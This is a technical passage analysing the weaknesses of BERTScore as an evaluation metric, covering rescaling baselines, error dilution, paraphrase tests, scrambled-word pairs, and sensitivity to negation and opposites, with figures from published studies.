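Even after rescaling, scores from different encoders are only roughly comparable. Rescaling sets random pairs to 0 and identical texts to 1, but two encoders can still behave differently in between. The baseline also comes from general web text. Two answers to different medical questions share a lot of vocabulary and style, so their floor is probably higher than .831. Both modern-bert-score and the implementation from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, accept a custom baseline. A team could compute one by scoring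 each of its candidates against the reference for a different item.

Most users probably never see a rescaled score, because the original package and both of these implementations leave rescaling off by default.

### How averaging dilutes an error

Dilution would occur even if the floor were zero. Suppose that a candidate and its reference both have *n* tokens and differ in *k* of them. Suppose also that each changed token's best match has a similarity of *s*, while all the other tokens match perfectly. The sum of the best matches is then (*n* − *k*) + *ks*. Dividing by *n* gives precision, recall and F1 alike:

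score = 1 − (*k*/*n*)(1 − *s*)

With 40 tokens, one changed token and *s* = .85, the raw score is 1 − .15/40 = .996. Rescaled with a baseline of .831, it is about .98. The effect grows with length:

| Tokens in each text | Raw score with one token changed | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .985 | .911 |
| 40 | .996 | .978 |
| 200 | .9993 | .996 |
| 500 | .9997 | .998 |

A correct paraphrase of the same 40-token reference can score much lower than the near-copy with the error. If almost every word differs a little and the best matches average .93, the paraphrase's rescaled score is (.93 − .831) / (1 − .831), or about .59, compared with .98 for the near-copy. A raw score of .93 is ordinary for a translation, since the designers' post gives .9311 as the average for the German-to-English data. By the formula, 19 of the near-copy's 40 tokens would have to be wrong, each with a best match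 of .85, before it scored as low as the paraphrase.

Common words may lower the paraphrase's score further. Ethayarajh found that the vectors of words such as "the" and "of" change with context more than almost any others. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that the cosine of BERT vectors understates the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgments. A paraphrase changes the context of these words much more than a near-copy does.

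Removing the floor doesn't help much with dilution. After rescaling, the loss from *k* changed tokens is

(*k*/*n*) × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *b*)

If the changed word matches no better than words in unrelated sentences do on average, then *s* equals *b* and the loss is *k*/*n*. For one token in 40 that is .025, the same loss as from counting single matching words. BLEU also counts longer runs of words, and one changed word affects those more. A sentence of 40 words has 37 runs of four words, and one changed word in the middle breaks four of them, so the share that match falls to 33 in 37, or .89.

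The formula leaves out the small shifts that a changed word causes in its neighbours' vectors. If each of the other tokens loses δ on average, the score becomes

1 − (*k*/*n*)(1 − *s*) − ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) δ

In the 40-token example, a δ of .01 lowers the raw score from .996 to .987 and the rescaled score from .98 to .92. The neighbours then account for more of the loss than the changed word. But δ would have to reach about .068 before the near-copy scored as low as the paraphrase. The size of δ depends on the encoder, the layer and the kind of change, and experiments with negations and numbers show its size better than the formula can.

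### Reading scores near the floor as high

Published evaluations often treat a raw score above .8 as good. Whether it is depends on the encoder, and some papers don't name theirs.

In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors. They tested it on questions from another medical site, using the physicians' replies as references. ChatDoctor had an F1 of .8446 and ChatGPT had .8406. They conclude that their model outperforms ChatGPT, and report a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹¹ for the difference in F1. The gap is therefore unlikely to be chance, but with a test set drawn from roughly 10,000 conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The gap of .004 is less than a third of the spread of either system's scores, which was about .014.

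Li and colleagues say only that BERTScore uses "pre-trained BERT". In *GEP*, a study of privacy leaks in small medical chatbots, Zhu and Tran (2025) concluded from experiments that the encoder was most likely RoBERTa. If it was RoBERTa-large, the rescaled scores are about .08 for ChatDoctor and .06 for ChatGPT, so both sets of answers scored barely higher against the physicians' replies than random sentences score against each other. Two sound replies to a patient can have little in common, so these scores are weak evidence about the quality of the answers.

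Zhu and Tran also compared the two systems and their own chatbot, ChatBioGPT, using BERT as the encoder, and the ranking of the three reversed.

| System | F1 with RoBERTa | F1 with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor | .8446 | .5335 |
| ChatGPT | .8406 | .5454 |
| ChatBioGPT | .8380 | .5662 |

They noticed that RoBERTa gave very high scores even to sentences that seemed completely irrelevant to each other, and suggested that it might detect deeper similarities that people can't see. A simpler explanation is that RoBERTa's scores have a high floor. They recommend the BERT version, which also ranks their own model first, for medical text because precision matters there. But lower scores don't make a metric stricter, and may only reflect a lower floor.

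*Clinical Insights* (2024), a later review of language models in medicine, cites ChatDoctor's higher F1 in the original comparison to show that smaller specialised models can be effective alternatives to large commercial ones. It also warns that metrics like BERTScore may overlook critical factual errors.

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used RoBERTa-large as the encoder in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, so the floor applies directly. They collected questions posted on the forum Reddit in September 2025 and had a language model summarise the replies to each one as a reference. Four open models then answered 11,515 of the questions. The rescaled figures below use a baseline of .831.

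| Model | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | .8483 | .10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .8403 | .05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .8333 | .01 |
| Gemma2-9B | .8329 | .01 |

Krishnappa and colleagues describe the raw scores as showing high semantic alignment. If the scores were rescaled with the slightly higher baseline that the designers' post implies, the two lowest would be negative.

One of their examples is the question "What's the strangest unsolved mystery?" The reference mentions the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass deaths, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. Gemma2-9B answered with Amelia Earhart's disappearance, which the reference doesn't mention. The answer's F1 was .823, or about −.05 after rescaling. It is a good answer to the question, but the score doesn't indicate that it resembles the reference.

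The study's central finding is a "semantic-lexical paradox". The answers share few words with the references, with single-word BLEU scores below 8 percent, yet the cosine similarity of the two texts is above 99 percent. Krishnappa and colleagues computed the cosine after averaging all the RoBERTa-large token vectors in each text into one. Averaging raises the floor further, because the parts of the vectors that differ between tokens tend to cancel out while the shared part remains. In the earlier toy example, the shared entry contributed 4 to each vector's squared length and the individual part contributed 1, for a similarity of 4/5. Averaging 20 such tokens with unrelated individual parts shrinks the 1 to 1/20, and the similarity of two unrelated texts becomes 4/4.05, or .99. So most of the paradox probably comes from comparing two scales on which unrelated texts score very differently.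 For the same reason, their calculation that Mistral-7B's cosine similarity is 16 times its BLEU score means little.

The ranking of the models may still be sound. Mistral-7B came first on BERTScore, MoverScore and cosine similarity, and the floor doesn't affect comparisons between systems scored in the same way.

Conversely, scores from another encoder can make a model look worse than it is. *DocTalk* (2026), a study of medical question answering, reports F1 scores of .66 to .69 for several language models and calls them moderate. Averages that low almost certainly don't come from raw RoBERTa-large scores, so they don't show that these models answer worse than ChatDoctor, which scored .84. The meaning of the .82 average for ChatCT's registry drafts also depends on the encoder. It would be slightly below the floor with the default English encoder, but could be a respectable score with multilingual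 BERT.

### Fixed cut-offs

Some evaluations count every answer that scores above a fixed value as correct. Many researchers who study whether language models can tell when their answers are wrong use this method, because they need to label each answer correct or incorrect. Common cut-offs are .5 for ROUGE-L and .9 for a cosine between sentence vectors. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human judgments of 450 answers, each graded by four people. A badly chosen cut-off gave nearly every answer the same label, and the best value varied with the task and the length of the answers.

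A cut-off of .8 on raw BERTScore with RoBERTa-large would fail in the same way. It corresponds to a rescaled score of about −.18, so the average pair of random sentences would pass. The Amelia Earhart answer would also pass. One of the lowest-scoring examples that Krishnappa and colleagues print, a bare list of office words such as "deadline" and "feedback", has an F1 of .7999, just below the cut-off.

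Raising the cut-off to .9 would reject most unrelated texts, but it wouldn't catch a wrong critical term. In the 40-token example, the text with the error scores .996 and the correct paraphrase scores .93, so any cut-off that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the text with the error.

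## Does shared wording hide an error?

The 40-token example, in which a near-copy with an error outscored a correct paraphrase, used made-up similarities. Testing whether this happens with a real encoder requires a reference, a correct candidate in different words, and a wrong candidate that reuses the reference's words. BERTScore passes if the correct candidate scores higher. In published tests it has passed 40 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the test and the kind of error. Much of that variation comes from whether the wrong candidate resembles the reference more than the correct one does.

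### Three conditions for a good metric

Hanna and Bojar began by writing down how a good metric should score correct and incorrect translations of the same sentence:

- Two correct translations, scored against each other, should get close to 1.
- An incorrect translation should score lower against a correct one than a second correct translation does.
- Of two incorrect translations, the worse one should score lower.

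They checked these conditions on three datasets, using the original package with rescaling. The smallest, TQ-AutoTest, contains German sentences that each contain a difficulty, such as an ambiguous word or a tricky verb tense, along with correct and incorrect English translations. BERTScore passed an example if it scored the second correct translation above every incorrect one. It passed 75.5 percent of examples, and BLEU passed 36.2 percent.

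Since 71 percent of the examples had two incorrect translations and the rest had one, random scores would succeed about 38 percent of the time (.71 × 1/3 + .29 × 1/2), so BLEU did no better than chance. The short sentences are probably part of the reason. Without smoothing, BLEU gives zero to any candidate that shares no run of four words with the reference, so candidates can tie at zero, and a tie counted as a failure.

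BERTScore got every example right where the error was an obviously wrong word, as with ambiguous words. It did much worse on function words (42.9 percent) and punctuation (40 percent). In one example, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?" and the correct alternative is "You're crazy, right?", but an incorrect translation, "You're crazy, are not you?", reuses nearly all of the reference's words. These categories are tiny, though, and 42.9 percent would fit three successes in seven.

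### Post-edited translations

The second dataset, PE2rr, allows a more direct test. Each German sentence comes with a machine translation, a post-edit (the same translation after a person corrected its errors) and an original reference translated independently from the German. In one example, the machine translation leaves out "who" and "have" from a sentence about women "branded as witches". The post-edit restores the missing words and changes little else. The original reference refers to women "declared as witches" who share "several common characteristics".

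Either correct version can serve as the reference. In what Hanna and Bojar call the easy setting, the reference is the independent translation, and the candidates are the post-edit and the uncorrected machine output. In the hard setting, the reference is the post-edit, and the candidates are the machine output, which is nearly identical to the reference but contains errors, and the independent translation, which is correct but worded differently. The table shows how often BERTScore ranked the correct candidate first.

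| Error in the machine translation | Sentences | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word order | 135 | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Untranslated word | 55 | 100% | 72.7% |
| Wrong word | 171 | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Wrong inflection | 72 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Wrong derivation | 16 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Missing word | 164 | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong contraction | 14 | 100% | 50.0% |

In the hard setting, BERTScore does no better than chance on every kind of error except untranslated words, which probably stand out because a German word has no close match in an English sentence. Both columns use the same sentences and errors. BERTScore works in the easy setting because the two candidates are nearly the same text, so differences in wording from the reference lower both scores about equally and the errors decide which scores higher. In the hard setting, the correct candidate loses points for its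 wording, and the errors in the near-copy often lower its score by less. Accuracy in the hard setting rose with the number of errors in the machine translation, as the dilution formula would predict.

Two correct translations of a sentence can differ slightly in meaning, as "several" and "some" do, so a small part of the independent translation's loss may be fair. BLEU did far worse, scoring below 50 percent in every category of the easy setting and below 13 percent in the hard one.

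The two correct translations in PE2rr averaged only .587 when scored against each other. Hanna and Bojar also used essays by non-native English speakers in which up to 11 annotators had corrected the same sentences. They took one annotator's corrected sentence as the reference and another's version, with five errors left uncorrected, as the candidate. By comparison, these candidates averaged .812. The two figures come from different kinds of text, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the same conclusion as the hard setting. Both essay versions are edits of one original sentence and keep its wording and style.

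### Does the score fall as errors accumulate?

The essays mainly tested the third condition, where the results look better for BERTScore. Hanna and Bojar left one to five errors in each candidate and compared its score with the score of the same sentence fully corrected. They also scored a third annotator's version.

| Errors left | Candidate with errors | Same candidate, fully corrected | Third annotator's version |
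|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .841 | .850 | .865 |
| 2 | .830 | .844 | .860 |
| 3 | .820 | .839 | .856 |
| 4 | .814 | .828 | .847 |
| 5 | .812 | .821 | .842 |

The scores in every row are in the order that the second condition requires. BLEU didn't consistently score the corrected sentence above the one with errors. Because the first column falls as errors accumulate, Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore also meets the third condition.

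That conclusion is less secure because the fully corrected sentences fall by the same amount, .029, although they contain no errors. Each row includes only sentences with at least that many errors to correct, and annotators differ more in how they repair sentences with more errors. The gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions is .009 with one error, .019 with three and .009 again with five. The table therefore shows that errors lower the average score slightly, but not that the drop grows with the number of errors. The errors are mostly grammatical, so few of them would change the meaning.

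### One error as the only difference

BERTScore's strongest results come from a much larger perturbation test, *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took machine translations into English that they had checked by hand and made exactly one change to each. They used 35 kinds of change, with about 1,000 examples of most kinds, and scored the original and altered translations against a separate human reference. BERTScore, with RoBERTa-large as the encoder, scored the original higher 98.1 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for BLEU. It did equally well on changes the researchers classed as critical, such as a wrong name or a missing subject.

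This design matches Hanna and Bojar's easy setting, and the results agree. But a correct ranking doesn't show how far the score drops. Karpinska and colleagues also divided each drop by the drop from replacing the whole translation with a single full stop. The ratio was .33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case, .067 for a pronoun of the wrong gender and .044 for a wrong number. On these averages, a correct translation in lower case would score lower than one with normal capitals and the wrong pronoun.

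*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) uses a harder comparison, in which the wrong candidate is the reference with one error inserted and the correct candidate is a paraphrase of the reference. For the reference "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase is "Emerging markets will remain weak" and the wrong candidate is "Emerging economies won't remain weak". BERTScore ranked the paraphrase first in 65.3 percent of all cases, and in 60.9 percent of those where the error affected meaning rather than fluency. The corresponding figures were 32.9 and 27.2 percent for sentence-level BLEU, and 48.3 and 46.9 percent for MoverScore.

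Chen and Eger attribute the gap between their results and DEMETR's to this difference in design. Neither DEMETR candidate is a near-copy of the reference, so shared wording doesn't favour the wrong one. Chen and Eger's own test may still be fairly mild, because many of its paraphrases come from translating a sentence into German and back, which tends to preserve much of the wording.

### How far can the correct candidate depart from the reference?

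Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, tested much freer paraphrases. Professional translators had reworded German sentences as much as possible while keeping the meaning, and these were then machine-translated into English. The wrong candidate was the starting sentence with its nouns shuffled. Across 1,452 sets of starting sentence, paraphrase and shuffled copy, the average lexical overlap with the starting sentence was .49 for the paraphrases and .99 for the shuffled copies. BERTScore and the other metrics clearly scored the shuffled copies higher.

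Some of the shuffled sentences are more clumsy than wrong. In one, about a shark injuring a 13-year-old on a "lobster dive", the shuffled copy has "dive lobster". Most readers would still understand it, so a high score isn't unreasonable. A second test used 100 sets with an overlap of .84 for the paraphrases and .94 for the wrong candidates. The metrics showed almost no preference, but on average slightly favoured the paraphrase.

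Kaster and colleagues also estimated how much wording matters in general. They fitted BERTScore as a weighted sum of four measures for each pair of texts:

score = α · meaning + β · syntax + γ · overlap + δ · word forms + error

Human ratings measured meaning, and single-word BLEU measured overlap. With every measure on the same scale, overlap had a weight of .61 and meaning had a weight of .27 on WMT translations. On a set of English sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the weights were .67 and .12. The four measures together explained about 70 percent of the variation in the scores.

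These weights probably overstate the role of wording somewhat. A program counts shared words exactly, while human ratings are noisy, and a regression tends to shift weight from a noisy measure to a precise one that is correlated with it. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because with the same ratings, Sentence-BERT, which compares one vector per sentence, had weights of .22 for overlap and .37 for meaning on the translations. Other metrics have this problem too. *ACES: Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets at WMT 2023* found that metrics using a reference still relied on surface overlap with it.

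### Scrambled words

Shared wording can also mislead when right and wrong candidates both have plenty of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the original BERTScore paper with PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs built by swapping words. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" can become "Flights from Florida to New York", which has the same words but a different meaning. Other PAWS pairs share most of their words and mean the same thing, so counting shared words barely separates the two groups.

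The researchers scored 667 examples and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of true paraphrases accepted against the share of false ones accepted as the cut-off score for calling a pair a paraphrase varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so random scores give .5 and perfect separation gives 1. The first column below is for ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the second is for PAWS.

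| Method | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | .707 | .527 |
| ROUGE-L | .740 | .536 |
| BERTScore (F1) | .761 | .685 |
| BERT trained on ordinary pairs | .963 | .351 |
| BERT trained on both kinds | – | .831 |

BERTScore beat all seven older metrics in the comparison, the best of which reached .650. Its advantage over chance shrank from .261 on ordinary pairs to .185 on PAWS, while BLEU's almost disappeared. So the contextual embeddings carry some information about word order, and BERTScore uses it.

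Still, an AUC of .685 means that a false paraphrase outscores a true one in about 31 of every 100 random comparisons, so no cut-off would be reliable. BERT reached .831 after training on scrambled examples, so a similar encoder can learn to tell many of these pairs apart. Averaging the best matches of an encoder not trained for the task doesn't achieve this. BERTScore's lack of task training did help it, since BERT did worse than chance after training on ordinary pairs alone, presumably because shared words are a good sign of shared meaning in those pairs.

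### Searching for changes that cost nothing

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged human-written translations and summaries in 18 ways, from dropping articles to swapping names. A metric passed a test if its average score fell steadily as the damage increased. The metrics passed most of the tests.

BERTScore's main failure was on summaries with the end cut off. Recall fell as the summaries lost text, but precision rose and F1 didn't drop. The researchers suspect that different summaries of the same article are more alike at the start than at the end. A summary that copied the whole article also had higher recall than the human summary, .332 against .266, though its F1 was lower, .065 against .223.

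They then automated the search for BERTScore's weak points. Starting from a human translation, the program tried deleting each token or replacing it with one of up to 16 alternatives. Eight were tokens that RoBERTa predicted as likely in that position, and eight were the tokens with the most similar word embeddings. The program kept the single change that gave the highest BERTScore against the starting text, then repeated the process until it had altered a set share of the text. For a 25-token sentence, each round tests up to 425 versions.

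He and colleagues looked through the altered sentences with high scores and found that many of the changes involved articles, pronouns and numbers, including dates and times. In the examples they print, the score went up:

| Change | Change in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| "a" to "an" | +0.37% |
| "seven" to "eight" coworkers | +0.28% |
| "This" to "These" | +0.52% |
| "He" to "They" | +0.17% |

These gains are presumably measured against a separate human reference, since no altered text can outscore an exact copy. They are tiny, but the scores should have fallen, because "eight coworkers" is a factual error. Several other metrics fell much further on the same altered sentences.

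A search like this finds the worst cases but gives little evidence of how common they are. When He and colleagues turned the patterns into general rules, such as switching pronouns, and applied them to the whole dataset, the rules fooled BERTScore on only some of the sentences. That fits DEMETR's 98.1 percent, because a single error usually lowers the score a little and only occasionally raises it.

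### Choosing between similar systems

Hanna and Bojar suggest that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing widely different systems than closely related ones, or several candidates from one system. This is consistent with the easy setting and DEMETR, where BERTScore ranked nearly identical texts correctly almost every time, because an error was the only difference between the candidates in those tests. Two versions of a real system also word many sentences differently without making them better or worse, and each rewording changes the score.

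A made-up example shows how this can hide the effect of errors. Suppose a new version corrects a one-word error in 20 of 1,000 test sentences, and each correction adds .02 to that sentence's rescaled score, for a total gain of .4. It also rewords 200 other sentences without changing their quality, and each rewording randomly raises or lowers the sentence's score by about .1. These changes partly cancel, but their sum has a standard deviation of .1 × √200, or about 1.4. The better version would then score lower about 39 percent of the time. With 10,000 sentences and the same proportions, the risk falls to about 19 percent.

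If the rewording consistently moves away from the references, a bigger test set would only make the wrong ranking more certain. If the 200 reworded sentences lost an average of .01 each, the total loss would be 2, five times the gain from the corrections. This could easily happen when the references are post-edits of one system's output, since they then share that system's wording. The advantage of shared wording can be large: in the hard setting, the uncorrected machine output beat an independent human translation about half the time.

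Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* that current metrics, not only BERTScore, are insensitive to small differences in translation quality, especially when the translations are good and the alternatives vary little. Many systems that developers want to compare today produce translations like these.

BERTScore can do well when quality varies a lot. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with human ratings of translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. BERTScore correlated with the ratings at .75, compared with .34 for ROUGE-L. The sample was small, and human raters scored two passages 56.7 points below the others. The study warns that the correlation depends on how widely the translations vary in quality, which a user is unlikely to know in advance.

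## Does the score notice a negation or an opposite?

The tests in which BERTScore ranked a near-copy above a correct paraphrase mixed many kinds of error. Negations and opposites need separate treatment because they can reverse a sentence's meaning while changing very little of its wording. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, describe an Arabic tweet that asked God not to forgive, which Twitter's translation feature rendered as "People are dead, starving in your presence, may God forgive you".

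BERTScore almost always falls when a translation gains or loses a "not". But reversing the meaning can lower the score hardly more than a harmless edit does, and the negated sentence can still outscore a correct paraphrase. Published tests make different comparisons, so some seem to disagree when they don't.

### Why opposites have similar vectors

BERT learned language by filling in hidden words. In "The soup was ___", both "hot" and "cold" are good guesses. The encoder computes a vector *h* for the gap and gives each word *w* a probability proportional to

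exp(*h* · *u*_w + *c*_w)

where *u*_w is a vector that belongs to the word and *c*_w is a constant that is higher for common words. Comparing two words gives

log (p(hot) / p(cold)) = *h* · (*u*_hot − *u*_cold) + (*c*_hot − *c*_cold)

If the two words are about equally likely in most gaps, the left side hardly changes from one gap to the next. Training then does little to push *u*_hot and *u*_cold apart. Words that fit the same gaps therefore end up with similar vectors, whether they are synonyms or opposites. Saadany and Orăsan call this the antonymy problem and give the example of "great" and "terrible".

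BERT and RoBERTa take word vectors as input, and the vectors for opposites start out close together. The encoder's layers then add information from the surrounding words. When a candidate copies the reference but replaces one word with its opposite, the surrounding words are the same, so the two vectors stay close. They aren't identical, because "terrible" appears near complaints more often than "great" does.

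Negation causes a different difficulty because "not" is a single token that can stand next to almost any verb, so the reversal has to show up in the vectors of the words around it. An early study, *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019), compared the probabilities BERT gave to a true and a false ending for sentences such as "A robin is a ___". Both sizes of BERT always gave the true ending the higher probability. When the sentence was negated, as in "A robin is not a ___", they always gave the higher probability to the ending that made it false.

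That test concerns BERT's guesses about a missing word, whereas BERTScore uses the vectors of words that are present. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, also note that Kassner and Schütze got results similar to Ettinger's, but that BERT completed the sentences correctly after extra training on a negation task.

The vectors do in fact change when a word is reversed. Saadany and Orăsan scored "Their pizza is the worst, if you like thin crusted pizza" against the same sentence with "best", and the result was .86. The sentence has about 13 tokens, counting punctuation. If "worst" had a similarity of zero with everything in the reference and the other tokens matched perfectly, the score would be 1 − 1/13, or about .92. The remaining .06 must come from the other twelve tokens, which lost at least .07 each on average.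 They probably lost more, because "worst" is likely to match "best" quite well. (If the scores are rescaled, the same bound holds as long as "worst" matches at least as well as words in unrelated sentences do.)

Harmless changes also make other tokens in the sentence match less well. Replacing "crusted" with "layer" gave a score of .90, a larger loss than one unmatched token could cause. The scores for this slightly odd description of the pizza and for a reversed verdict on it differed by .04.

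### Whether the score falls at all

Many tests negate a reference and score the result against the original. The score has to fall, because an exact copy gets the maximum of 1. These tests can show how far it falls, but not whether a negation lowers the score of an ordinary candidate, which already differs from its reference.

DEMETR, the perturbation test by Karpinska and colleagues, shows whether BERTScore notices these changes because it scores a translation and its altered version against a separate human reference. The researchers negated sentences by hand, for example by changing "a presidential committee recommended the resignation" to "didn't recommend". For opposites, they replaced one word, for example changing "the pain" to "the pleasure" in a sentence about a man who could not relieve it with medication. BERTScore gave the altered version a lower score for 99.6 percent of the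 negations and 98.3 percent of the opposites.

A metric's score can fall almost every time a sentence is negated or a word is replaced with its opposite, but only by a little. DEMETR measures these falls on a scale where replacing the whole translation with a full stop counts as 1. On that scale, Anschütz and colleagues report falls of .15 for negation and .09 for opposites with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. With a small version of BLEURT that they retrained on negated sentences, the fall for negation was .93.

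Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*. They damaged 2,000 English news texts in several ways and scored each one against its original, expecting negation to lower the score sharply. The table gives approximate average BERTScores, which are rescaled.

| Damage | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Negation | .81 to .86 |
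| All words shuffled | a little above .2 |
| Almost all words dropped | close to 0 |
| Last phrase repeated many times | 0 |

The range for negation covers four metrics, including BLEU, so BERTScore did about as well on this test as BLEU, which counts matching runs of words. Koch and colleagues also tried idf weighting, and BERTScore stayed in the same range. They increased the severity of most kinds of damage step by step, but they applied negation only once.

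The result is more surprising because their encoder was a large DeBERTa model with extra training on natural language inference (NLI), which involves telling contradiction from entailment. BERTScore uses the encoder's token vectors and not any prediction it could make about a pair of sentences, so most of that training may not help.

Some of the high scores may be fair, though. Koch and colleagues warn that the experimental program that added the negations may have negated only parts of some long news sentences. In one example, "He's quick, he's a very complete player and in great form" becomes "He's quick, he's not a very complete player and in great form", which leaves two of the three claims about the player unchanged. They also acknowledge that they had no human ratings and that nobody knows exactly how far a good metric's score should fall.

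### Compared with a harmless edit

The size of a fall means little unless we know how far the score falls when the meaning survives. Saadany and Orăsan tested this on 100 restaurant reviews. They edited each review by hand in four ways and scored each version against the original. For "But the staff was so horrible to us", the versions were:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| One harmless change | But the staff was so horrible to him |
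| One reversal | But the staff was so nice to us |
| Both changes | But the staff was so nice to him |
| Nonsense | But the team was so to him |

BERTScore averaged .85 for the reviews with one reversal. All three metrics tested (BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore) scored the harmless change within three points of the reversal on a scale of 100. They did separate the nonsense from everything else. So BERTScore gave nearly the same score to a review that now praised the staff as to one that still complained about them.

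The test is small, and "harmless" only means that the sentiment stays the same. Changing "us" to "him" changes who received the bad service, so a careful reader would also give the edited text a lower score. The .85 comes from edited English reviews, although the study is about translation.

BERTScore did better on real translations. Saadany and Orăsan had 1,400 English tweets translated into Romanian, Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese and then back into English. Annotators marked whether each translation kept the sentiment of the original. BERTScore's average fell consistently as the number of sentiment errors rose, while METEOR's barely moved. For 300 Arabic and Spanish tweets translated into English, translations with a sentiment error scored eight points lower on BERTScore than those without. But a translation that gets the sentiment wrong probably has other faults too, so the lower scores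 may not come from the reversed word alone.

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, compared the falls with human opinion instead. They wrote 34 templates for altering sentences and applied them to text from six tasks, including translation and summarisation. One template turns "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday". Fifteen computer science graduates rated how much each kind of change alters the meaning, from 0 to 10. The researchers then computed

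deviation = (change in human score) − (change in metric score)

with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If people take off .9 for a negation and the metric falls by .05, the deviation is −.9 + .05 = −.85. For negations and opposites in translations, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore all deviated substantially from the human ratings.

This measure penalises any metric with a narrow range. With RoBERTa-large, a completely unrelated sentence still gets a raw score of about .83, a fall of only .17. If people deducted the full 1 for such a sentence, the deviation would be −.83, almost the same as in the negation example. A large deviation could therefore reflect the high score that even unrelated sentences get as much as any failure to detect negation. Sai and colleagues normalised the scores to lie between 0 and 1, but raw BERTScores nearly always lie in that range already.

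The narrow range can also make BERTScore look better than it is. Sai and colleagues found that, like people, it did not penalise alternative correct references. Yet in Hanna and Bojar's post-editing data, two correct translations of a sentence averaged only .587 against each other after rescaling. On RoBERTa-large's raw scale, that would be about .93, which looks nearly perfect. Sai and colleagues' human ratings are still valuable because few of these studies asked people how much a negation matters.

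### Compared with a correct paraphrase

When BERTScore is used to choose between candidates, it should score a correct paraphrase higher than a negated near-copy of the reference. The best evidence on this is a test by Chen and Eger, in which BERTScore scored the paraphrase higher in about 61 percent of cases across nine types of error that affect meaning, including negation. They made the negated candidates with a program that adds a negation to the reference or removes one.

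Most existing metrics also did badly on negation and on wrong names, numbers, pronouns and adjectives. On these errors, most of them scored the paraphrase above the text with the error between about 10 and 80 percent of the time, while metrics built directly on NLI models did so more than 90 percent of the time. The existing metrics did best on added words, missing words and scrambled word order, which are easier to detect by comparing tokens.

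*Semantic Similarity as a Window into Vector- and Graph-Based Metrics* (Leung, Wein and Schneider, 2022) reports average scores for negated sentences and for paraphrases, though the two groups contain different sentences. The researchers used a public dataset in which people had rated pairs of English texts from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent). It had only two negated pairs, so they took negated sentences from two biomedical collections and wrote a positive version of each, for instance changing "have not been molecularly defined" to "have been molecularly defined". The average for negation covers 20 pairs.

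| Pairs | Number | BERTScore | Sentence-BERT | S2MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence and its negation | 20 | .99 | .88 | .92 |
| Paraphrases (rated 5) | 164 | .96 | .90 | .74 |
| Unrelated texts (rated 0) | 198 | .89 | .28 | .36 |

On average, BERTScore scores a sentence and its negation higher than two sentences that people judged equivalent. The raw gap is only .03, but if the scores are rescaled so that unrelated texts average 0 and a perfect match stays at 1, the paraphrases score about .64 and the negated pairs about .91. Sentence-BERT correctly scores the paraphrases higher than the negated pairs, but only slightly.

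The last column helps separate the two causes of the problem. S2MATCH turns each sentence into a graph of its concepts and their relations, then measures how much the two graphs overlap. These graphs mark negation explicitly, so similar vectors for opposites can't explain its high score. The overlap stays high because the negated sentence's graph differs only by one extra mark. Any score that averages over all the parts of a sentence will have this problem, even if every part is represented perfectly. This also explains BLEU's high score in the Munich experiment on news texts.

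This comparison has weaknesses. Twenty pairs is a small sample, long scientific sentences dilute a single "not" more than short ones do, and the paraphrases came from news, web forums and other general sources. Chen and Eger's design is better because both candidates share one reference. Still, Leung and colleagues' averages are consistent with dilution, and so is one of their short examples, in which "You should do it" and "You should never do it" had a BERTScore of .97, slightly above the average for true paraphrases.

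In two examples from Saadany and Orăsan, BERTScore was higher for a translation that changed a tweet's sentiment than for one that kept it. The first reference was "What is this amount of happiness, I don't understand!" The translation had "anger" instead of "happiness", along with a harmless change at the end, and scored .89. The second translation began "My love is like clouds" where the reference had "Sweetie like clouds". The annotators judged that it kept the sentiment, but it scored .52.

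### Newer encoders

All of these experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and most used RoBERTa or an encoder of about the same age. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated them with newer encoders such as ModernBERT, or with the large language models that some researchers now use to produce the vectors, so it is unclear whether the findings hold for those encoders.

*Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) still predicts that embedding metrics will give a high score to the Czech sentences for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work", although it reports no scores for them. It adds an LLM judge partly for this reason. Czech, unlike English, negates a verb with a prefix, so "chodí" becomes "nechodí". There may be no separate token for "not", and the negated verb can match the positive one.

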